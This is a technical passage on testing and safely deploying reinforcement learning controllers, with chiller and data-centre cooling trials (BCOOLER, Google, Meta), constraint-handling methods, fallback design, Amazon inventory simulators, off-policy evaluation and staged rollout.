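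At one point, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, although both measured nearly the same water. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so setting the chiller to 45°F gave a main reading of 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F.

This saves energy if the main sensor is right. If it reads 2°F too low, the water is really at 47°F and the controller is breaking the limit without any record of it. BCOOLER could not tell which sensor was wrong, so someone has to check with an independent thermometer. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor also causes trouble, because a setting of 47°F then produces water at 47°F, and the controller will exceed the limit until its model adjusts.

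The settings also take effect at different speeds. A change in water flow takes effect in about five minutes, but a chiller may switch on or off only once every two hours, so before stopping one the controller needs to check that the others can carry the load for that long. The order in which the chillers start can change only every few weeks. BCOOLER's networks predicted outcomes 15 minutes ahead, which is long enough for flow but far too short for the other two. The team used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers and left the starting order out of the project, so the learned part of BCOOLER controlled less than its 12-part action suggests.

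### Two trials, with savings of 9% and 13%

At each site, BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily for about three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the water and the building were still affected by the previous controller. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it. If load means the cooling delivered, this matching also stops a controller from looking better just because it cooled the building less.

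BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old controller at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It kept most measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Trane had tuned the old controller's rules before the trials, so it was harder to beat than the controller at an average plant would have been.

Three months is short for a test like this. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a test with about 45 days on each controller can reliably detect a 9% saving only if daily energy use varies by no more than about 15% after matching for weather and load.

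Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the machines run close to capacity, which leaves less room for improvement. Both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and one set of published results runs from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August. The saving over a full summer is therefore unknown, as is how well BCOOLER stays within its limits during a long heatwave, when those limits matter most.

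The averaging could make this gap more important. Suppose the plant uses 100 kW in mild hours and saves 15%, and uses 400 kW in hot hours and saves 5%. If half the hours are hot, averaging the two percentages by time gives 10%. The actual saving is 15 + 20 = 35 kW out of 500 kW, or 7%. A building owner who wants to predict an electricity bill needs the 7% figure.

The saving at one site grew during the trial. The model may have improved as it collected data, but the team was also fixing software, and the autumn weather left more room for savings. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed.

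The trials also included no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Each would have needed weeks of live operation in comparable weather. It is therefore unknown how much the uncertainty margin reduced violations, or whether training only on BCOOLER's data helped. Part of the saving may not have needed learning. The old controller kept the condenser-water temperature setting constant, while BCOOLER varied it and chose lower settings on average. A written rule that adjusts this setting to the weather might capture some of the gain, and an operator could test this by adding the rule to the trial as a third controller.

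### Safeguards in data centres

BCOOLER grew out of Google's work on cooling its own data centres. In 2016 Google introduced a system that recommended settings to its operators, who found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sends settings directly to the plant every five minutes.

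The newer system drops low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the command against its own limits, which can stop an error in the cloud software from reaching the equipment. The software also monitors the connection and checks for violations. If a limit is broken, the plant moves smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant allows, accepting smaller savings as a result.

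Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They measured energy per unit of cooling against the data centres' own past performance. The comparison adjusts for the amount of cooling but not for weather or other improvements, so it is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's alternating days. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Google's better-known 2016 claim of a 40% reduction has been criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

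Sources disagree on whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat leaves it out because Google might have used predictive control instead. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and a search that picks the best one. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's core method reinforcement learning and say it is similar to the one in Google's data centres. BCOOLER fits the definition used here because it kept retraining on the results of its own actions. Google's system probably did the same, since its savings grew along with its training data, but the company has not published enough detail to confirm this. Either kind of controller would need the same limits and fallback.

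Meta gave its controller much less authority. In Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a learned policy chooses only how much air the supply fans deliver, while the building's existing system still manages temperature and humidity. An earlier post by Meta (2022) explains that a single miscalculation in a live experiment could cut power to a data centre. Meta therefore trains the policy in a physics simulator, starting from real past conditions and trying many airflow settings in each. The simulator also lets Meta train the policy for weather the site has never had.

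In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within specification. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so cutting airflow by only about 7% saves 20% of fan energy. A small, steady adjustment to one setting is easier to supervise than changes to twelve. Meta was extending the method to its other data centres in 2024, but its account describes no uncertainty margin and no rule for handing back control.

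Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on stored records and ran it in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit. Before release, the researchers inspected its proposed actions without carrying them out. The operator first let the policy control 4 units per room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. Each command was the average of the policy's five most recent outputs, which prevented sudden jumps but slowed the response to an emergency.

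Air-cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14–21%, with no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours. The researchers measured the largest savings, with the policy controlling every unit, by comparing a few days in October and November with two days under the old controller in May. The absence of violations is encouraging, but by a standard statistical estimate, it is consistent with up to about 13 hours of violations a year. The old controller also kept the cold aisles below the limit in a two-week comparison.

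| System | What it sets | Main safeguards | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER (Luo and colleagues) | Chiller-plant settings | Two kinds of limits, uncertainty margin, return to old rules | 9% and 13% of plant energy | Old controller on alternate days |
| Google (Gamble and Gao) | Data-centre cooling settings | Confidence filter, checks in the cloud and on site, smooth return to old rules | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Past performance |
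| Meta | Airflow only | Simulator training, existing temperature and humidity controls | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Old controller's airflow setting |
| Chinese server rooms (Zhan and colleagues) | Fans and water valves | Penalties in the reward, gradual expansion, smoothed commands | 14–21% of air-cooling energy | Old controller in other periods |

Each percentage has a different base, so they cannot be ranked against each other. In one of the Chinese server rooms, the 21% saving amounts to about 1% of the servers' electricity use.

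Results from live deployments remain rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that such evidence has not kept up with the algorithms. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a simulator for liquid-cooled data centres and proposes moving from simulation to a small physical test plant, then to limited control of non-critical equipment. The project had completed only the simulation stage.

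### Penalties, fixed limits and corrections

A penalty puts a price on breaking a limit. If letting a room get one degree too warm for an hour saves 50 euros, the best policy breaks the limit when the penalty is 40 euros but not when it is 60. The BCOOLER team rejected this approach because it was very hard to get specific prices from the people who ran the plants.

Zhan and colleagues did use penalties. For each temperature sensor, they subtracted a multiple of

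ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

from the reward. This function is 0.13 when the temperature is two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and 2.13 when it is two degrees above, so the policy starts losing reward before it breaks anything. On a test installation with 22 servers, multiplying the penalty by 5 or 10 made little difference to energy use, and the temperature stayed within its limit each time. Some rival learning methods on the same equipment used less energy but let the temperature go too high. A penalty can work well, but the reward alone does not guarantee it.

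A fixed limit removes the trade-off but may leave no allowed action. Su and colleagues separate methods for power systems that are designed to guarantee limits, provided the model is accurate, from penalties and related methods, which only encourage a policy to respect them. They also distinguish limits that apply at every moment from limits on an average. A room that spends 50 minutes at 23°C and 10 minutes at 29°C averages 24°C over the hour, so it would meet an average limit of 25°C even though its servers overheated.

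BCOOLER enforces its limits by discarding candidates, which requires a list of candidates to choose from. For a policy that outputs a single action, Dalal and colleagues designed a correcting layer that makes the smallest change needed to meet the limit. It assumes that the next measurement changes in proportion to the action:

next value ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current value, a is the action, and g is the effect of each part of the action, which a network estimates from the current state. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer replaces a with

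a − λ·g, where λ = (c + g·a − C) / (g·g)

Suppose a server room is at 24.5°C, with a limit of 25°C, and the policy outputs cuts of 10 percentage points each to fan speed and valve opening. If each point cut from fan speed adds 0.04°C and each point cut from valve opening adds 0.03°C, the predicted temperature is 24.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 25.2°C. This is 0.2°C over the limit, so λ = 0.2/0.0025 = 80. The cuts shrink to 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 points for fan speed and 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 points for valve opening, which brings the predicted temperature down to 25°C.

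The smallest change does not always save the most energy. Keeping the full fan cut and reducing the valve cut to 3.3 points would also meet the limit and would probably save more, because fan power falls steeply with speed. The simple formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time, but a plant with 24 observation constraints may often need several. It also cannot handle a choice such as running one pump or two, because there is no intermediate setting.

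In four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay away from walls, the correcting layer prevented every violation, even during training. The researchers also tried penalties that began at six different distances from the wall. All of them led to many violations, and no distance worked best across the tasks. One reason is that a learner has to break a limit, often repeatedly, before it can learn from a penalty. The 2026 review of data-centre methods describes a similar result for cooling, in which correcting the actions of a policy that had first imitated an existing controller led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did, and still saved energy.

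These methods can work together. Action constraints are easy to enforce and should always be fixed limits. For predicted measurements, a margin or a correction can handle most cases, and a penalty during training can reduce how often the policy needs correcting.

### When handing back control is risky

The old controller ran both BCOOLER sites by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to hand control to BCOOLER. The old controller took back control automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Trane and the DeepMind team could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations worried them. Trane then had to turn it back on by hand, which kept the plant from switching back and forth every few minutes.

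A fallback works only if the old controller can handle the plant's condition when it takes over. Suppose a learned controller stops one of two chillers at noon, and that chiller has to stay off for two hours. By 12:30 the load has risen to 700 tons, but the remaining chiller can supply only 500. If the old controller takes over then, it still can't restart the stopped chiller until 14:00, so the building will be 200 tons (about 700 kW) short of cooling for 90 minutes.

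The controller therefore needs to check, before each action, that the old controller could still take over safely afterwards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Their method lets a learner depart from a trusted policy only as long as its total cost so far, at every step h, satisfies

learner's cost ≤ (1 + λ) × trusted policy's cost + h·b

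The cost could be the number of degrees above a target temperature, added up over time. λ and b set how much extra the operator will tolerate. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, if the trusted policy would have built up a cost of 20 after ten steps, the learner's cost may reach 1.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 24. Nobody can observe what the trusted policy would have done, so the method calculates a safe allowance from known bounds on how quickly costs and conditions can change. Each action must also leave enough of the allowance for later steps.

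Yang and colleagues say their method could help with data-centre cooling, for example, but they tested it on scheduling computing work. Their guarantee assumes that small differences in the plant's condition have limited effects once the trusted policy takes over. That assumption suits a gradual change in water temperature much better than a chiller with a two-hour restart delay. For such a chiller, leaving the on-off decision to fixed rules, as BCOOLER did, is simpler and probably safer.

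A faulty sensor can also make the fallback fail, because the old controller often relies on the same reading. If the main temperature sensor sticks at 44°F, both controllers will act as if the water is cold enough. To handle this, the plant needs either a fixed safe setting that does not depend on the sensor or a second sensor to check the first against.

Google's system hands control to the old controller gradually, because a sudden jump in every setpoint can cause trouble. This delays the old controller's response, so the handover should be quick for settings that protect equipment and slower for the rest.

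During the BCOOLER trials, the old controller ran each plant every other day, so staff would soon have noticed if it had stopped working properly. After a permanent switch to the reinforcement learning controller, the old one might go unused for months while technicians replace pumps and recalibrate sensors. Scheduling one day a month on the old controller, starting in mild weather, would show whether it can still run the plant.

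## Testing before release with simulators and past records

BCOOLER's live trials took about three months at each site and compared one new controller with one old controller. A simulator built from past records can compare hundreds of policies in far less time, and a team can rerun the same bad week as often as needed. Simulation only helps if its results predict what happens after release. Amazon trained stock-ordering policies in two different simulators, then tried them on real products, and has published unusually full evidence on how well the simulated results predicted the real ones.

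### When history can be replayed

The simplest simulator replays history. It gives a new policy the demand, prices and delivery times of past weeks, and recalculates whatever depends on the policy's own orders, such as stock levels. Replay is sound if the replayed quantities would have been the same whatever the policy ordered. Maggiar and colleagues treat customer demand, purchase cost and selling price as unaffected by the orders, as long as the policy does not set prices. Demand here means everything customers wanted, including what they could not buy because the shelf was empty.

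Outside retail too, replaying past records is a fair test only if the system's own decisions would not have changed them. The owner of a 1 MWh battery can replay last year's electricity prices because one small battery hardly moves them, but a company with a tenth of the market's batteries cannot, since its sales would have lowered the evening price. On a power network, one switching decision changes the flow on many other lines, so a simulator has to solve the physical equations again at every step.

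The condition can fail even in retail. Customers who often find a product sold out may stop looking for it, and a very large order may earn a discount or use up the vendor's stock. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives an example with two warehouses, in which a retailer has always kept most of its stock in New York. Its records show how it served customers in Los Angeles from there, but not how it would have served them with stock in both cities. Replaying the recorded demand is still valid, but the simulator also needs a model of which warehouse ships each order. The paper trains a neural network to predict this. Because the network is trained on the same records, its predictions for a very different placement of stock need to be checked separately.

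The Chinese retailer JD.com uses a fixed rule for the same problem. The simulator in *ORPR* (2025) records a lost sale when the customer's local chain of warehouses is empty, even if other regions have stock. This rule is easy to check, but it will be wrong whenever staff ship from further away.

An operator can check whether stockouts reduce later demand by looking in its own records for products that ran out only because a delivery was late. If demand for these products stays lower after restocking than demand for similar products that stayed in stock, empty shelves drive customers away, and the simulator should include this effect.

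### How Amazon's sales records became a simulator

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) uses weekly records of 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. For each product and week, its simulator runs the policy to get an order, adds any deliveries that are due, and sells as many units as demand and stock allow. The reward is the revenue from those sales minus the cost of the units ordered.

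In this replay with invented numbers, every order arrives a week later. The shop actually ordered 10 units a week, while the new policy orders 15, then 20, then 10.

| Week | Demand | Real stock | Real sales | Replayed stock | Replayed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

The new policy sells 62 units where the shop sold 48. All 14 extra sales come from the third week, when the shop ran out, so nobody recorded the full demand of 30. Amazon estimates this missing demand from visits to the product's web page:

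demand = units sold while in stock + C × page views while out of stock

where C is the share of views that normally lead to a sale. If 320 views produced 16 sales before the product ran out, C is 5%, and 280 later views imply 14 lost sales. This uses more information than Alibaba's extrapolation from the time of day. It can still go wrong, for example if one disappointed customer checks the page five times. In the table, the whole advantage of the new policy depends on this estimate.

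Records of delivery times also have gaps, because a week without an order has no delivery to measure. Madeka and colleagues filled these gaps by sampling from a forecast.

Every step of the replay is simple arithmetic, so a program can calculate how a slight change to each number in the policy would affect the total reward. The training method, DirectBackprop, uses these calculations to repeatedly adjust all the numbers in the direction that raises the reward, so it does not need to try random orders to find out which ones work.

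### How many products a replay needs

Madeka and colleagues also proved a limit on the error of a replay. Suppose N independent products each have complete records for T weeks, and a team compares M policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's simulated average reward per product is within

T · (Rmax − Rmin) · √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

of its true value, where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards. With 80,000 products, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.008, so the error is at most 0.8% of the largest possible range. Comparing a million policies raises this only to 1.0%. The selection error described earlier therefore stays small when there are many products.

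The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the most extreme product sets the range, and 0.8% of that range can exceed the difference between two good policies. Products also aren't independent. A recession or an unusually warm December affects thousands of them at once, and two years of data on 80,000 products contain only two Decembers. When the team has to fill in missing data, the bound also includes a term for the error in the filled-in values, and adding more products doesn't reduce that term.

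### From the replay to 10,000 real products

The team trained on the first 104 weeks and tested on the last 19. The table gives each policy's reward as a percentage of the reward possible with perfect knowledge of the future. The standard rule sets a target stock level from a demand forecast, and the adjusted rule corrects that target for delivery times. Random search is another way of training a neural network.

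| Policy | Starting with no stock | Starting with the real stock | Starting with the standard rule's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 29.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Adjusted rule | 47.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Random search | 55.9 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| DirectBackprop | 58.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

In the last column, DirectBackprop earns 21% more than the standard rule (23% in the paper's text) but only 7% more than the adjusted rule, which uses no reinforcement learning. Random search does better when starting from Amazon's actual stock.

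Amazon then ran DirectBackprop live for 26 weeks, randomly dividing 10,000 products between it and the existing production system. Inventory fell by 12%, give or take 6 points, and revenue did not change significantly. This result is useful because holding less stock frees money and warehouse space, but it is a much smaller improvement than 21% more reward.

Madeka and colleagues noted that in their simulator, vendors always delivered the full order and there were no limits on how much or how often the policy could order. They warned that such gaps could make the comparison between policies meaningless, because a policy that always buys too much may do better in reality when vendors deliver too little.

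### A richer model of deliveries

In the original simulator, the whole of an order arrives on one random date. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, replaced this with

units arriving j weeks after the order = min(U, ã) · ρ(j)

Here ã is the order after rounding to the vendor's case size or minimum, U is the most the vendor can supply, and ρ(j) is the share that arrives in week j. Suppose the policy orders 90 units of a product that comes in cases of 12. The ordering system rounds this up to 96, but the vendor can supply only 72 and sends half (36 units) after one week and a quarter (18 units) in each of the next two. In the original simulator, the retailer would have received all 90 at once.

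U can't be observed when the vendor fills the order completely, so the team trained a neural network to generate realistic sequences of deliveries for a given order. They trained it on purchase orders for 250,000 products up to February 2019 and tested it on orders from the following year. The network predicted timing well, and orders that it gave a 25% chance of fully arriving by a certain date did so 24% of the time. It was less accurate about quantities, since for every 10 extra units it predicted would arrive within two weeks, about 11.5 did.

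In a replay with the richer delivery model, the policy trained in the original simulator earned 9.6% more than the standard rule, and a policy trained with the richer model earned 17.8% more. That comparison favours the second policy because it was trained with the same delivery model used in the test. The live trials, which each compared one policy with Amazon's production system, are a fairer test. Trial 1 is the 26-week test discussed earlier, but the reported reduction in inventory is now 15.2%, which is within the earlier estimate's margin of error.

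| Change against the production system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery model in training | Original | Richer | Richer |
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In Trial 1 the policy ordered 31% more, yet it held less stock and sold no more. In the 2022 replay it had ordered less than the other policies. Incomplete deliveries would explain both results. A policy trained as if every order arrives in full runs short, orders again, and often orders more than the vendor has. If a vendor can send only 75 units, an order for 131 brings no more than an order for 100. In Trial 2 the retailer ordered less but must have received more, since both sales and stock rose.

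This is a likely cause, but it is unproven because the trials covered different products and periods and none ran the two learned policies side by side. The policy in Trial 2 also held 11% more stock, and the reward formula has no separate charge for storage, so part of the gain may have come from buying more. Trial 3 is more convincing because the team chose a policy that it expected to hold about as much stock as the production system. The reward rose by 2.7% with only 3.3% more stock.

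The team also replayed Trial 1 in both simulators to see whether they would have predicted its effect on inventory. The real effect fell within the richer simulator's confidence interval. Andaz and colleagues do not claim this for the original simulator, and their conclusion covers only inventory. The rewards suggest that even the richer simulator is too optimistic. In its replay, the Trial 1 policy earned 9.6% more than the standard rule, but the live trial found no significant gain over the production system.

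A delivery model that is accurate for the old policy's orders can still fail on the new policy's, so the team also compared the model's errors in the two halves of Trial 3. Of 25 comparisons, one showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance alone would produce. Some of the intervals were as wide as 10 points either way, so the team could have missed a moderate problem.

### Keeping a simulator accurate

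More recently, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*) checked Amazon's simulator against two real deployments. One covered about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 for three months. They replayed the deployed policies one week at a time and compared the simulated and actual total units arriving at the warehouses. The simulator was off by 13.2% on average in the longer deployment and 11.8% in the shorter one.

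For the year-long deployment, simulated and real values were also compared week by week for individual products. A slope of 1 means real values rise by the same amount as simulated ones.

| Quantity | Slope | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70 | 24% |
| Deliveries | 0.67 | 47% |
| Inventory | 0.90 | 81% |
| Sales | 0.99 | 92% |

Sales match well partly because they mostly follow demand, which the simulator copies from the records. Orders, which the policy itself produces, match worst. Timing probably accounts for some of the mismatch. If the simulator places an order for 100 units one week too early, both weeks are wrong for that product, but the monthly total is right. Such an error is acceptable when a planner is estimating how many lorries to expect in a month, but not when predicting whether a particular product will run out on Friday.

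Despite these errors, the simulator produced better training data than old records did. Wang and colleagues trained two identical networks to forecast warehouse arrivals, one on simulated runs of the new policy and the other on real records from earlier policies. When forecasting two weeks ahead, the network trained on simulations had errors of 11.7% in the longer deployment and 15.3% in the shorter one, compared with 14.8% and 27.8% for the network trained on records. The records were real, but they described how the warehouses filled up under a different policy. Adjusting the forecasts with the first weeks of real results cut the error further, at best from 9.4% to 6.9%.

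A simulator also goes out of date, and ordinary records may not reveal it. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that keeps placing its old orders and sells out, so its records never show whether a larger order would have sold. If demand keeps growing, the store loses a little more each week, and the total loss grows with the square of time. A weekly loss that rises by one euro each week adds up to 55 euros after ten weeks and 210 after twenty.

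Parikh and colleagues prove that recalibrating from everyday records is enough when a change has ended and those records reveal the new best action. Otherwise, the operator can gain by trying other actions. When mistakes are expensive and there may have been no change, the researchers recommend trying other actions at random, in a sample of stores and for a fixed period. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy beat keeping the original policy by more than a few per cent when stocking mistakes were cheap. The strategies that included experiments usually did best when mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines.

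### Five tests before release

Before testing a particular policy, a team can try its training program on textbook problems with known answers. Maggiar and colleagues did this with problems involving perishable goods, lost sales and a choice between two suppliers, and their program matched or beat the established methods. The policy meant for release can then go through five tests.

| Test | Evidence that passes it |
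|---|---|
| Run the old policy through a withheld period | Orders, deliveries, stock and sales each match the records, and the simulator reproduces the effect of a past change of policy |
| Vary the uncertain parameters | The new policy stays ahead throughout the range that the records support |
| Replay rare events | Losses stay below a limit set in advance, and the operation recovers within an agreed time |
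| Search for failures | A search of agreed size finds no plausible conditions that cause an unacceptable loss |
| Compare with a tuned incumbent | The gain is larger than the simulator's error in predicting such gains, and covers the cost of running the new system |

The withheld period has to come after the data used to build the simulator, because withholding random weeks would leave later data in the set used to build it. Checking each quantity separately reveals errors that would otherwise cancel out, as when orders are too high and deliveries too low. Reproducing the effect of a past change of policy is the most informative test, because a simulator that is accurate for the old policy can be badly wrong about a new one, whereas one that overstates every policy's costs by 12% still gives the right percentage saving. If the new policy is expected to save 3%, and the simulator missed the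 effect of the last change by 5 percentage points, it isn't ready to evaluate the new policy. Simple checks that results change in the right direction, like the engineering unit tests for BCOOLER, can catch cruder faults.

For each uncertain parameter, the team needs a range and a rough estimate of the value at which the new policy stops being better. Suppose the new policy beats the old one by 6% when vendors deliver 95% of what is ordered, beats it by 3% at 85%, and loses by 1% at 75%. If past deliveries have ranged from 82% to 96%, the new policy passes. The team also needs to vary parameters together, since slow and incomplete deliveries do more harm in combination. Testing every combination of five parameters at three values each takes 243 runs. The team should vary the starting stock too, because it changed which policy came first in the 2022 replay. If a policy was trained on varied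 fill rates, the team should test it on some rates that were not used in training.

Rare events are hard to replay because the records contain so few. Amazon's delivery tests used orders up to 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted both demand and supply. Testers can add rare events by applying a real shock, such as the spike in grocery sales after the earthquake in Ecuador, to other products and seasons, or by simulating the loss of a supplier for six weeks. The people who would have to deal with the consequences should set the limits on losses before seeing any results. The test also needs to include the fallback, which may take over at the worst moment of the event.

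Random runs often miss unusual failures. A set of conditions that comes up once in 10,000 runs has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300. A search program does better by varying the demand, delays and sensor readings, within plausible limits, to make the new policy do as badly as possible compared with the old one. Without that comparison, the search could return conditions that would hurt both policies, such as a strike at every port.

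The engineers then have to decide whether the policy or the simulator caused each failure. They should also inspect the best runs, because during training the policy may have learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator. For example, Madeka and colleagues explain that if a simulation credits leftover stock at a high price when it ends, the policy will learn to buy too much.

The final comparison is fair only if the existing system has been tuned about as much as the new one. In the 2022 replay, a modest adjustment to the standard rule closed almost two-thirds of the gap to DirectBackprop. Tests should also use data that was not used to choose the policy, as Alibaba's offline tests did. Even then, the simulated gain is likely to be too high. The table compares simulated gains with live results for four systems, two of them from Rawat's survey.

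| System | Gain before release | Gain in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, original simulator (Madeka and colleagues) | 21% more reward | No significant change in revenue, 12% less stock |
| Amazon, richer simulator (Andaz and colleagues) | 18% more reward | 3.5% and 2.7% more reward |
| Meta, advertising bids (Rawat) | Over 0.5% | 0.17% and 0.16% |
| YouTube, video compression (Rawat) | 6.3% fewer bits | 4% fewer bits |

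The ratios are rough because the baselines differ both within and between rows. But the live gain was smaller than the simulated gain every time, and these are systems that their companies chose to publish. A team that needs a 3% gain to cover its costs should be wary of a simulated gain of 4%.

### Estimating a policy's value without a simulator

Sometimes nobody can build a good simulator, because customers or drivers respond to the decisions in ways that nobody has modelled. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made while another policy was in charge. The basic method gives more weight to the records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do:

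estimated value = (1/n) · Σ w(i) · G(i)

w(i) = product over all steps of [probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the old policy took it]

Here n is the number of recorded sequences and G(i) is the return of sequence i.

Suppose a depot's old policy holds a van for ten extra minutes in one case out of ten, chosen at random, and the new policy would always hold it. Each record of a held van gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, because it also stands in for nine cases in which the van left at once. Records of vans that left at once get a weight of zero. For three decisions in a row, the old policy matches the new one with probability 0.1³, or once in 1,000 records, and that record gets a weight of 1,000.

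With 1,000 such records, the estimate is right on average but varies so much that it is almost useless. There is a 37% chance that no record matches, which makes the estimate zero. If one record matches, the estimate is the return from those three vans alone. If two match, it is the sum of their returns, about twice what it should be. For ten decisions in a row, it would take ten billion records to get one match on average.

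The problem is milder when the policies are similar. If the old policy took the new one's action nine times in ten, 73% of three-step records match the new policy at every step, and each gets a weight of 1.37. But the problem still grows with the number of steps. In one of Rawat's examples, the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 over 4 steps to 256 over 16 and 5.8 billion over 64.

Analysts can reduce this variance in several ways. They can leave out the factors for decisions made after a reward arrived, since those decisions could not have affected it. They can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which introduces a small bias but prevents the most extreme estimates. They can also use no weights and instead fit a model that predicts the return from each situation and action, though the estimate is then only as good as the model. A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's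 prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors. In principle, it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right.

All these methods need records that include the actions the new policy would take in similar situations. They also fail if something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the result. For example, a buyer who hears about a television advert may order more just before demand rises, and the records will make large orders look more profitable than they are. Weighting also needs the probability that the old policy would choose each recorded action, and it fails on records from most ordering rules and plant controllers because these systems always take the same action in the same situation.

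Adding randomness on purpose solves this problem but reduces performance. For two weeks, Meta varied its advertising bids by about 5% on a fraction of its traffic to collect training data. Performance fell by about half a percent, which Rawat reports was close to the most the platform would accept. Replay suits inventory well because it avoids this loss. It doesn't need a past order that matches the one being tested, as long as demand does not depend on the order.

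### Why varied past policies make better records

Rawat tested how well these methods rank policies in a simulated market where the true ranking was known. A firm offers 40 customers, one at a time, one of six discounts from 0% to 25%. Customers compare each offer with the average of past offers, so a firm that discounts heavily today sells less at the same discount later. The analyst ranks six policies using 500 recorded sequences. The best policy charges full price about three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks a discount at random.

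The experiment compared three sets of records. In the first, the firm chose every discount at random. In the second, it followed a short-sighted policy with some random variation. The third combined records from seven past policies, each used for whole sequences. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true values, averaged over ten repetitions, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

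| Method | Random discounts | One short-sighted policy | Seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Weights | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |

Random discounts did badly, even though they include every action many times, because they keep the average discount near the middle of the range. The records therefore contain hardly any customers who have grown used to paying close to full price. The best policy spent 75% of its time at average discounts lower than almost any in the random records. Its average discounts always stayed within the range of the mixed records, because one of the past policies had also charged full price most of the time. With the mixed records, the policy chosen using the fitted model fell short of the best policy by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.21 with the random records. The true values of all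 six policies lay between 3.61 and 3.95.

This experiment is an analogy for logistics. It has no stock, vehicles or delivery times, and it mainly depends on the effect of price on demand, which plays no part in a retailer's ordering policy. But in logistics too, a policy gradually creates its own conditions. If a warehouse varies each order at random around the usual amount, it will keep roughly the usual stock, so its records won't show how it copes with half as much. This matters less with replay, since the simulator can calculate the lower stock level, but a great deal where replay fails, for instance if a dispatcher wants to know how drivers would spread across a city under a new policy.

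Companies that change their policies every year or two already have varied records, provided they keep them and note which policy was in use. But if one policy ran in winter and the next in summer, the analyst has to separate the effect of the policy from that of the season, a complication that Rawat's market did not have.

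## Trying the system live: shadow running, alternating periods and staged rollout

A dispatcher who wants to know how drivers will spread across a city under a new policy eventually has to run it. A cautious operator introduces it in four stages. The system first computes decisions that nobody carries out, then advises staff, then controls a small part of the operation, and finally takes over more sites.

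| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Stop if | Advance when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Missing data, slow computing, forbidden commands, disagreements with the incumbent | How the operation responds | The system proposes a command that breaks a fixed limit | Every decision has been on time for two weeks, and engineers can explain the largest disagreements |
| Advice to an operator | Facts that staff know and the system lacks | Results without a person filtering the decisions | Staff reject a recommendation as unsafe | None of the last 200 recommendations was unsafe, and staff reject few |
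| Limited control | How people and machines respond, and the size of the effect | Effects of full scale, and most rare failures | Losses pass a level set in advance | The planned period is over, and the margin of error rules out a loss that matters |
| Wider release | Effects of scale, differences between sites, slow changes | What would have happened otherwise, unless some sites keep the old system | An alarm sounds, in which case the affected sites go back to the old system | Each new group of sites does about as well as the last |

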